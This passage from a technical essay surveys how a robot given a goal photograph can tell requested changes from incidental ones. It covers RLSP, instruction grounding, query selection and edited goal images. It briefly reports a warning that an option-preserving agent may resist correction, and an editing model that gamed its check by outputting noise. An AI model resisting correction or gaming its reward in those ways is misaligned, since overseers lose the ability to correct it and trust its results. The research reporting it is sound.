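Objects also move at different rates, and the system in *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) learns a separate rate for each one. Suppose the post moves in 60% of weeks and the kettle in only 5%. At home, this difference doesn't make the kettle more likely to be the request. The kettle had to leave its shelf in the ordinary way before anyone could want it back, so its rate counts equally whether the sender wants it back or not, and cancels out of the comparison. In a laboratory where the experimenter had moved the requested object on purpose, that object would differ however rarely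 it normally moved. The kettle would then be twelve times as likely as the post to be the request, because drift explains its move so poorly. At home, the inference depends instead on how often people want such a move undone. A log showing that the kettle always returns to its shelf within a day would be better evidence of that than its rate of movement.

If the sender has just arranged the objects for the task, photographed them and moved them away again, nothing else has had time to change, so all three differences are requests. Most laboratory goal images are made this way. An old staged photograph, such as one taken to show the robot what a tidy kitchen looks like, is harder to interpret. The sender chose where to put the kettle and the post, so those two differences are probably requests. But the vase hadn't arrived yet, so the sender can't have decided to leave it out.

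### What the current scene reveals

The earlier argument for leaving the starting scene alone, that people have already arranged it to suit themselves, also makes that scene evidence of what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some time before the robot starts. She usually picks actions that serve her own reward function, with occasional mistakes. The robot sees only the state $s_0$ that she leaves behind, and looks for the reward parameters θ that make this state most likely:

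$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \ln \sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions τ that Alice could have followed to reach $s_0$.

For example, suppose Alice has two equally short routes across a room, and one of them goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, so the vase has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five crossings. If she cares a lot, it nearly always survives. An intact vase after five crossings is therefore strong evidence that she wants it intact.

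The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified, with a weight that sets how much the specified reward counts. Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where the specified reward usually left out something that mattered.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on distance from the start | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest path | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
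| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to harvest, with no specified task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Passes | Only at a low weight | Only at a low weight | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions only a door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

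The battery tests are the most relevant because they require an irreversible change that Alice wants. Both penalties count taking a battery as a side effect, much as relative reachability penalized slicing the loaf. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the still-running train that Alice uses batteries to keep the train running. In the train test without batteries, the agent penalized for distance from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it where it was.

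RLSP fails on the faraway vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. When the algorithm instead considers every possible starting position for Alice, some of her routes pass the vase, and the robot avoids it.

The algorithm also requires an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, almost any goal could explain what she did. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid but can miss what she wants done. For example, two apples in a basket after an estimated 100 steps would suggest that she doesn't care much for apples.

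These grid worlds were small enough to enumerate every possible past, and the researchers supplied the features and the rules of motion. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. This version, Deep RLSP, learns its features with an encoder.

1. Starting from the observed state, learned models simulate backwards to a possible past.
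2. From the start of that past, the system simulates forwards, with Alice following the current guess at her reward.
3. It raises the reward for features that were more common in the backward run and lowers it for those that were more common in the forward run.

If the guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward run breaks it, but the backward run can't because it started from an intact vase. The update therefore corrects the guess.

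Deep RLSP learned from a single state to balance a simulated two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell. The state included joint speeds, so it held more information than a photograph. When given ten example states of running backwards, Deep RLSP scored 7,917, compared with 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewards the agent for resembling the average of the example states, scored 12,829. That method, which is close to planning toward a goal image, did well when one state summed up the task, but it couldn't balance the cheetah on one leg and failed in several of the grid worlds. Lindner and colleagues also found the backward models hard to train, and their MuJoCo experiments didn't test whether Deep RLSP avoids side effects.

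### When the photograph and the current scene disagree

The photograph of the kitchen shows no vase on the counter, but there is one in the current scene, which suggests that someone wants it there. The photograph could help RLSP by providing the earlier state from which Alice started. Everything that differs now would then have changed since the photograph was taken, and people would have made many of those changes.

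But the same reasoning applies to the kettle, since someone also took it off its shelf and left it on the table. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping the scene as it is, while the specified reward usually calls for a change. Their robot maximizes a weighted sum of the two. If the specified reward measures closeness to the photograph and the inferred reward in effect measures closeness to the current scene, the sum again penalizes distance from the starting scene, with a single threshold for every change.

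The inference becomes more useful if it accounts for effort. Someone had to bring the vase in, fill it with water and arrange the flowers, which is hard to explain unless they wanted flowers there. A person who didn't care where the kettle went might well leave it on the table after making tea. So the vase's position is better evidence of a preference than the kettle's.

Suppose the robot estimates that a vase of flowers is ten times as likely to be on the counter if the sender is happy with it as if the sender wants it gone. In the drift model, the chance that the vase is the requested change then falls from one in three to about 5%, and the chances for the kettle and the post rise to about 48% each. The robot now has enough evidence to leave the vase alone, but not enough to choose between the kettle and the post.

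Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into Alice's own task and the conditions she always respects, such as not breaking vases. The robot would keep only the conditions. If several people have acted in the room, the conditions should be the same for all of them, while their tasks vary. This would keep the vase from being broken, but its place on the counter might count as part of one person's task and be dropped.

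Both versions of RLSP also treat the room as the work of one person. In the earlier case, a flatmate retrieved the vase, so its presence shows only that the flatmate wants it. A scene can also result from neglect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The kettle may be on the table for the same reason.

Some newer systems use both past and present scenes without simulating anyone's actions. The model in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) places objects in a partly arranged room based on the user's earlier arrangements and the objects already there. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds the option of leaving an object unplaced, and notes that objects already in the room can settle conflicts between preferences inferred from earlier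 arrangements. By that reasoning, the vase would stay on the counter. But these systems are given the objects to place, whereas the kitchen robot has to work out which objects those are.

### Could the robot do the rest without this change?

A robot could also test whether each change is necessary for the rest of the image. For each difference $i$ in the set $D$ of pictured differences, it looks for a plan that produces every other difference in $D$ but not $i$. If no such plan exists, the change is necessary; otherwise, the robot treats it as incidental.

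The test works well when one object blocks another, as in the earlier case where the vase stands in the kettle's place on the shelf. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, formalize this idea by looking for the smallest sets of features that would make the goal unreachable if the robot had to leave them all unchanged. In the shelf example, the vase is such a set by itself.

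The test correctly shows that the robot can do everything else without touching the vase on the counter. But the robot can also remove the vase and move the post without touching the kettle, so the test classifies the kettle as incidental too. It rejects every change that is independent of the others. If the sender wants the kettle returned and the vase removed, the test wrongly prohibits both.

The test can also wrongly authorise a change. If the vase now stands where the post was last week, the robot can't put the post back without moving the vase. The test therefore counts moving the vase as necessary, even though the post is itself incidental. A change is necessary only for some goal, and the test takes the rest of the photograph as that goal. The test can't identify the request, but once the robot knows that the request is the kettle, the test reliably shows which other changes the kettle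 requires.

### Instructions and general knowledge

A short instruction such as "put the kettle back" can identify the requested change if the robot connects it to the right difference. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called GRIF that is trained to do this. It has one encoder for instructions and another for pairs of images showing a scene before and after a task. Training moves the encoding of an instruction closer to that of its own pair and away from those of other pairs. The researchers use pairs because instructions usually describe a change, such as moving a pan to the left, and a picture of the finished scene doesn't show what has changed.

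GRIF was trained on about 7,000 robot recordings with instructions and 47,000 without. In three toy-kitchen scenes, it clearly beat every competing method on eight of 15 new instructions and roughly matched the best of them on the rest. A version that matched instructions to the goal image alone failed almost completely. In another test, with only 3,000 labelled recordings, the system ranked the correct pair among its top five out of 256 for 73% of instructions.

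GRIF's training pairs come from short recordings, so most of the difference between the two images is the task. Two images of a kitchen taken a week apart would also differ in other ways, which GRIF hasn't learned to separate from the task. He and Myers (2023) explain in *Goal representations for instruction following*, an article about the project, that early versions often matched instructions to images by scene instead of by task. To prevent this, they took up to half of the wrong answers in training from the same scene as the right one. Even so, the robots they tested sometimes misunderstood instructions, and some began an unrequested task after finishing the right one.

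A language model can instead write the change mask directly. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the scene to GPT-4o as a list of 19 numbers, such as the positions of a robot's gripper, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", the model marks which numbers matter. When the instruction is only "Stay away", GPT-5 first compares a demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the demonstrator was avoiding. Its suggestions included the correct full instruction 76% of the time.

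| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that matter | Share of numbers that matter that are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by the model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

With clear instructions, the mask includes every relevant number, plus about one irrelevant number for every four relevant ones. In a change mask for the kitchen, errors like these would mostly mark accidental changes as requested.

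Hwang and colleagues reduce the harm from bad masks by not deleting the unmarked numbers. They train the reward model with an additional loss

$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\, \big\lvert r(s^{(j)}) - r(s) \big\rvert$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ matters, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to that number. The reward model learns to ignore the unmarked numbers but can still use one if the demonstrations show that it matters. When the researchers deleted the unmarked numbers instead, performance was good with perfect masks and poor with the language model's. On a real robot, their method with the language model's masks led to trajectories that fell 45% less far short of the best available than those from a method without masks.

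In the kitchen, a photograph and a vague sentence can clarify each other in a similar way. If the sender writes "put it back", the photograph rules out the vase by showing no place for it. That leaves the kettle and the post, and a language model would probably pick the kettle. *GoalLadder* (2025) applies the same idea to pairs of images by giving a vision-language model a goal in words and having it judge whether two images differ "in terms of achieving the goal". If the model answers well, it ignores differences in the light and the vase.

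Even a clear instruction helps only if the robot uses it. *LangForce* (2026) tested a policy that outputs movements from camera images and an instruction. Across 24 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 47.8% of attempts when trained with instructions and 44.6% when trained without them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the picture was usually enough to guess the task. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), three such policies kept going to the location of the scene's original task, even when the instruction named another object. A policy that has often cleared vases off counters might do so again when the sender asks only for the kettle. A planner with an explicit mask avoids this failure because removing the vase is not part of its objective.

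Even without an instruction, a vision-language model could use general knowledge to judge that changes in daylight or the ripeness of fruit are unlikely to be requests, and that people rarely photograph a kitchen because they want the flowers changed. But this knowledge describes the average household, so it doesn't fit the sender who threw the vase away.

### Acting while still unsure

These estimates are probabilities, and turning them into a mask of zeros and ones discards what they say about doubt. The planner can use the probabilities directly. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the sender wants patch $i$ to match the photograph. The mask objective from earlier becomes

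$$\sum_i p_i \lVert \hat z_i - z_{g,i} \rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_i (1 - p_i)\, \lVert \hat z_i - b_i \rVert_1$$

where $b_i$ is the patch as it would be if the robot did nothing. For an object that accounts for $w$ units of distance, leaving it alone costs $pw$ and changing it costs $\lambda(1-p)w$. The robot therefore makes the change if $p/(1-p)$ exceeds λ. The size $w$ cancels, so a large vase no longer counts for more than a small kettle.

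This is the decision rule from the section on errors, with λ as the ratio of the two harms. At λ = 2, the robot acts when the probability that a change was requested is above 0.67, as it should for the post. The box of papers would need its own λ of 50. The rule also requires absolute distances. With squared distances and λ = 1, if there were a 90% chance that an object's move was requested, the robot would move it only 90% of the way to its pictured place.

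The robot may also learn more later, for example when the sender comes home. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, treat side effects as a consequence of this delay. In their model, the agent doesn't know the true reward $R$, only a probability distribution over possible rewards. At each step there is a fixed chance $c$ that a person reveals it. Until then, the best policy maximizes

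$$\bar R(s) - \frac{c}{1-c}\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(s^{\varnothing}) - V_R(s)\big]$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the possible rewards. $V_R(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ once it knows the reward is $R$, and $s^{\varnothing}$ is the state it would have reached by doing nothing. The agent does what seems best on average and is penalized for any loss in its ability to do what the person turns out to want. The formula also discounts later rewards more heavily.

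The fraction $c/(1-c)$ serves as the penalty weight, where $c$ is the chance of hearing from the sender at each step. The weight is about 0.05 when that chance is 5% and 1 when it is 50%. By the formula, the weight shrinks to zero as the chance approaches zero, which makes sense because an agent that will never learn more has no reason to keep its options open for a correction. The paper's text mistakenly says that the weight grows without limit in this case.

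This model suggests that the robot in the kitchen should start with the changes it is most sure of and leave the vase until last, because the sender may speak up before the robot reaches it. If the robot has to move the vase, it should put it where it can easily be fetched again.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation by this standard in two small grid worlds, revealing the true reward after ten steps. Over 1,000 random rewards, the cautious agent did better than an ordinary one 78% of the time in a world with a crate to push, but only 49% of the time in a world with a person to avoid. The researchers don't know why the results differ. They also warn that an agent that values its own options may resist correction. Designers also rarely know the distribution of possible rewards. A goal image helps with this because if only the kettle, the vase and the post are in doubt,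 there are seven possible requests.

### Choosing what to ask

If the robot can ask, it should choose questions whose answers would change its plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents question people, defines the value of a fact in this way, so asking about a fact has no value if the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true. For example, the robot doesn't need to ask whether the sender wants the vase gone if the vase is on a ledge it can't reach. A fact's value also depends on what the agent already knows, so the best second question may depend on the first answer.

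*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how to find the features worth asking about. It sorts features into those the robot may change, those the robot must not change, and those the robot isn't sure it may change, which the robot leaves alone until it has permission. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch in an office. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others require opening a door, with or without moving a box. The algorithm finds the best plan with no restrictions, then forbids what that plan changes, finds the next best plan, and so on. One box and one door appear in none of these plans, so the robot needn't ask about them.

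If the robot may ask only one question about a few features, the algorithm picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done with a different question. In one variation, the robot could ask whether it may leave a door open or whether it may walk on the carpet. It asks about the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

In the kitchen, this method would reduce the 12 objects to three, since a planner with the whole photograph as its goal would change only the kettle, the vase and the post. The method can't reduce the list further, because the planner would change all three if allowed to.

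The 2020 method is for a robot that has no permitted plan, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible before finding one or learning that none exists. Suppose the kettle is in a cupboard behind some glasses and plates. To get it out, the robot has to open the cupboard and move either the glasses or the plates. The chance of permission is 50% for the cupboard and 60% each for the glasses and the plates. Starting with the cupboard takes 1.7 questions on average, because if the answer is no, the robot needn't ask about anything else. Starting with the glasses takes 2.24, even though a yes is more likely. Zhang and colleagues calculated both averages for an abstract version of this problem.

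The same reasoning applies to the three differences in the kitchen. Based on the current scene, the kettle and the post each had about a 48% chance of being the change the sender meant, and the vase had a 5% chance. Asking about the kettle is better than asking about the vase, because the answer about the vase would probably be no, and the robot would still be undecided between the other two. If the answer about the kettle is yes, the robot returns the kettle. If it is no, the chance that the sender wants the post moved rises to 91%, which is above the threshold of 0.67, so the robot can move the post without asking again.

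## Goal images produced by image-editing models

A robot can use an image-editing model to produce its goal image from a photograph and a written request. For example, it photographs the kitchen and gives the model the photograph with the instruction "put the kettle on the shelf". The model returns a picture of the same kitchen with the kettle on the shelf, and a planner or policy then tries to make the real kitchen match the picture.

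The editing model starts from a photograph that contains the vase, the post and today's light, so a faithful edit keeps them. The goal cost then penalizes changes to the vase, as it did for the fruit bowl in last week's photograph. Any difference between the photograph and the edited image that the instruction doesn't explain comes from the editing model.

### From subgoals to finished scenes

SuSIE, from *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), is an early version of this pipeline. Its editing model takes the current view and the instruction and generates a subgoal, an image of the scene a few moves ahead. A policy that isn't given the instruction then tries to reach the subgoal for a fixed number of steps, after which the model generates another subgoal from the new view.

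Other early systems generated video or used general text-to-image models without training them for the task. According to *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, the video systems tended to invent objects or confuse similar ones, and the images from the text-to-image models often departed from the original scene.

Newer systems do more to keep the rest of the scene unchanged. *GIFT* (2026) prompts its model for a side-by-side image, with the current view on the left and the same view after the task on the right, and blends features of the current view into the new picture. *PROVE*, from November 2026, prompts OpenAI's gpt-image-2 to make the changes that the instruction requires while preserving the camera viewpoints and "unrelated scene elements". *PROVE* uses the result only to help judge whether a robot has succeeded, not as a goal for the robot to pursue.

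Some systems don't generate a picture of the goal. *ImageWAM* (2026) feeds an editing model's internal features into a network that predicts actions. Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to turn the current latent and a sentence into a goal latent. Their disc reached the named zone in 84% of trials with this method, compared with 100% when they used a goal image. Without a picture, nobody can check for unrequested changes before the robot moves.

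### What an editing error does

Suppose the editing model puts the kettle on its shelf but also erases the vase. The planner can then match the goal image more closely by removing the real vase, as it could with last week's photograph. Similarly, if the model shifts the vase 10 cm along the counter or invents a cup, the planner can get a closer match by shifting the real vase or fetching a real cup. A garbled label on a jar does less harm because no action can reproduce the garbled letters, but the robot might still turn the jar if that gives a closer match.

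An impact penalty can't correct these errors if it uses the same distance, measured from the starting scene, because every change still has a threshold of 1.

The model also has to fill in details that the instruction omits. For example, neither "Put the kettle back" nor the current photograph shows where the kettle used to stand. The sender could supply last week's photograph as a second input, for reference only. If the kettle is in a closed cupboard, the model has to draw it even though it isn't visible in the current photograph, and may draw a different kettle.

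### Robots that pursue edited images

*Goal Images Are Control Targets* tested how much the choice of image editor matters. The researchers kept the policy, GR-MG, fixed and gave it an instruction and an edited image for each task on a simulated table top. In multi-step tasks, each edited image became the source for the next edit, so errors could build up. The table shows success rates.

| Source of the goal image | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
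|---|---|---|---|
| True final frame | 73.6% | not tested | not tested |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 63.3% | 18.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, unmodified | 50.3% | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| No image, instruction only | 59.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |

On single steps, the robot was less successful with images from the unmodified FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weights editor, than with no image. Nano Banana Pro (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image) produced much more realistic images than SGE-Goal, but realism had almost no relation to success. On a second simulated benchmark, which resembles real robot scenes more closely, Nano Banana Pro came first with 12.5%, ahead of SGE-Goal's best version at 10.4%.

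SGE-Goal is the researchers' own training method. It first predicts two masks, one for where the objects to be moved are now and one for where they should end up. It then trains the editor with an extra loss on changes outside both:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\big\lVert (\hat I - I_0) \odot (1 - M) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $I_0$ is the source photograph, $\hat I$ the edited one, $M$ the two masks combined and $N$ the number of pixel values. This is an impact penalty with a change mask, applied to the picture instead of the robot. Without the destination mask, five-step success fell from 30.9% to 3.5%.

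The method still makes mistakes. In one example, the editor drew a magenta block in a drawer from which the robot had just taken a blue one. The researchers also acknowledge that SGE-Goal can disturb nearby objects more than an editor that changes very little.

Across the editors, success depended most consistently on whether the picture showed the right object in the right place. Invented objects correlated only weakly with success (0.05 to 0.29). This offers limited reassurance, because the success rate measures only the instructed task. A robot that moved the right block and also cleared away something else could still be counted as successful.

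Giving the policy the instruction as well as the image can limit the harm from editing errors. The researchers trained another policy that accepts an instruction, a goal image, or both. With images alone, it succeeded 16% to 36% of the time, depending on the editor. With the instruction as well, it succeeded 45% to 49% of the time, because it made little use of the image.

### How often editors change too much

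Image-editing benchmarks now score whether the model preserved the rest of the image separately from whether it made the requested change. *MTEdit* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that "only authorized changes are visible". The benchmarks use different pictures and measures, so their results don't combine into a single error rate.

*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) tests image-editing models on tasks such as marking where two lines cross and filling in a particular shape. Nano Banana Pro made the right change in 53.0% of cases, but it made the right change and left everything else as it should be in only 48.7%. So about 8% of its otherwise correct edits damaged something else. Two of the eleven tasks called for no edit. If every task had the same number of cases, the published totals imply that Nano Banana Pro passed about 65% of the no-edit cases and Qwen-Image-Edit about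 60%.

If 8% of edits to a kitchen photograph also made an unwanted change, and these errors were independent, a chain of five edits would introduce at least one unwanted change about 34% of the time. The true figure could be quite different, because real kitchens are more cluttered than line drawings.

*LEDGE* (2026) used an editor to repair generated pictures that didn't match their descriptions. Of the pictures the editor failed to repair, 9.5% violated a requirement they had met before the edit. Editing with a generic instruction also broke 63 pictures that had been correct. That number fell to 23 when a model first looked for faults and then wrote the instructions, apparently because it often recommended no edit. A request like "Tidy the kitchen" may similarly spoil parts of a scene that were already right.

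*ACEdit* (2026) tested ten edits in a row. A model scored each final picture from 1 to 5, with higher scores for fewer unrequested changes. The unmodified editor scored 3.03, and the version designed to limit drift scored 3.85. The researchers also chose one or two "anchor" objects in each scene that no instruction could mention, so any change to them was certainly unwanted. A robot's owner could use the vase as an anchor.

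The newest models do better. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 cases and scored how well each preserved whatever the instruction didn't concern. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored highest on preservation. In 56.6% of cases it got full marks for all three of preservation, following the instruction and visual quality, so at most 43.4% had a preservation fault. The true share is probably much lower, because Yang and colleagues found that the leading models preserve scenes well and mostly fail at working out what the instruction requires. The kettle's old photograph would be an additional input image, and on cases with several input images Sunburst got full marks 52.6% of the time.

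Better training can reduce unwanted changes further. The training method in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lowered the average pixel change outside the object to be edited from 0.204 to 0.187 for FLUX.1 Kontext, a reduction of 8.4%. This measure counts a slight shift in brightness across a wall as well as a missing vase, so it is a poor guide to how many objects a robot would wrongly move.

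### Comparing the edit with its source

An edited image comes with a source image and an instruction, so the robot can check the differences before it moves. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) explains why a check needs the edited image, the source and the instruction. The instruction is needed to judge the requested change, and the source to judge what the editor should have preserved.

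Chen and colleagues built such a check to train their editor. A vision-language model infers from the instruction what should change, compares the two pictures, and lists requested changes that are missing and visible changes that nobody requested. A language model merges duplicates and drops from the second list any change that the instruction "directly implied". The vision-language model then checks each picture against the merged lists.

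In the kitchen example, the list of differences might include the kettle on the shelf, an empty space on the table and a missing vase. The instruction accounts for the first two but not the missing vase, so the robot should reject the picture.

The check was fairly accurate in Chen and colleagues' own test. Two people confirmed that 553 of the 565 listed faults were visible and found no obvious omissions in 58 of 60 groups of pictures. Checking a group of 16 pictures took about 16 seconds.

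At that speed, the robot can use a strict check, because wrongly rejecting a picture only delays it by a few seconds, while the sender may lose a vase if it wrongly accepts one. If 10% of edited pictures contain an unwanted change, and the check rejects 90% of those and 10% of the good ones, it accepts 810 good pictures and 10 bad ones out of every 1,000. The share with an unwanted change falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the robot needs only about 1.2 pictures on average to get one that passes.

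Finer comparisons are harder. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two edits better preserved the source image. GPT-5.1 agreed with human experts 76.9% of the time, and the team's own judge model did so 81.8% of the time. Many of these pairs are probably harder to judge than a missing vase, but a model could still miss a small object that has moved slightly.

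An editing model can also learn to exploit the check. When Chen and colleagues rewarded their model only for avoiding unrequested changes, it learned to produce noise, and the count of unrequested changes fell toward zero. Rewarding it only for making the requested changes led it to alter too much of the rest of the image. They needed both rewards, on separate scales, to avoid both failures.

### Shadows, contact and displaced objects

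A literal version of the check rejects correct pictures. When the kettle moves to the shelf, its shadow moves from the table to the wall, and its reflection disappears from a polished worktop. *PICABench* (2025) counts it as an error when an edit leaves out such effects. But Jiang and colleagues' method for local edits requires everything outside the edited region to stay the same, and a shadow can easily fall outside that region, so a picture with the correct shadow may fail this requirement.

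Generating more pictures doesn't solve this problem. If the check rejects every picture with a correct shadow, only pictures without one will pass. The missing shadow may matter little to the robot, but the same bias applies to objects. In the earlier case where the vase stands where the kettle should go, a correct picture must show the vase moved, although the instruction doesn't mention the vase. A strict check rejects that picture and may accept one in which the kettle merges with the vase. The editor that Chen and colleagues trained made a milder error of this kind when instructed to include a cake, adding the cake but replacing the dish that was already there.

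*Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) instructs its judge to answer "no" when uncertain about shadows, contact or support, so the judge will tend to reject good edits rather than accept bad ones. That suits a robot that can ask for another picture, but not when every correct picture has the feature that makes the judge uncertain. The judge would then reject them all and the robot would never return the kettle, which is a false prohibition.

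The necessity test from the previous section works better here because we already know the request from the instruction. Under this test, the kettle's new shadow counts as part of the requested change, while the removal of a vase from the counter counts as accidental. The result still depends on how accurately a model represents the physical scene.

*ACEdit* notes that comparing an edited image with its source can't separate unintended changes from required ones if nothing in the image is meant to stay the same. The instruction "Make the kitchen ready for guests" comes close to this, since it could explain moving the post, the vase or almost anything else.

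The robot could also accept only some of the differences and use those as a change mask, so that an edit that erased the vase would still be usable for the kettle. But the edited picture has to line up with the camera's view. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) preserved the source image outside a mask and got results that looked badly stitched together when the editor had changed the viewpoint. For simple moves, Yang and colleagues' system can avoid this by cutting and pasting part of the image with ordinary software, which leaves every other pixel unchanged.

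*PROVE* uses its edited image only to refine written conditions, then checks the outcome against those conditions. Its judgements of 6,500 robot attempts in simulated kitchens agreed with people's 87.9% of the time when it wrote the conditions without an edited image, and 96.8% when it used one to refine them. Agreement fell to 90.4% when the judge also saw the edited image while checking the outcome. The researchers suggest that the image led the judge to penalise valid results that looked different. A robot could likewise take the condition "the kettle is upright on the shelf" from the picture and ignore how the picture shows the vase. As with a sketch or a crop, though, that alone wouldn't protect the vase.
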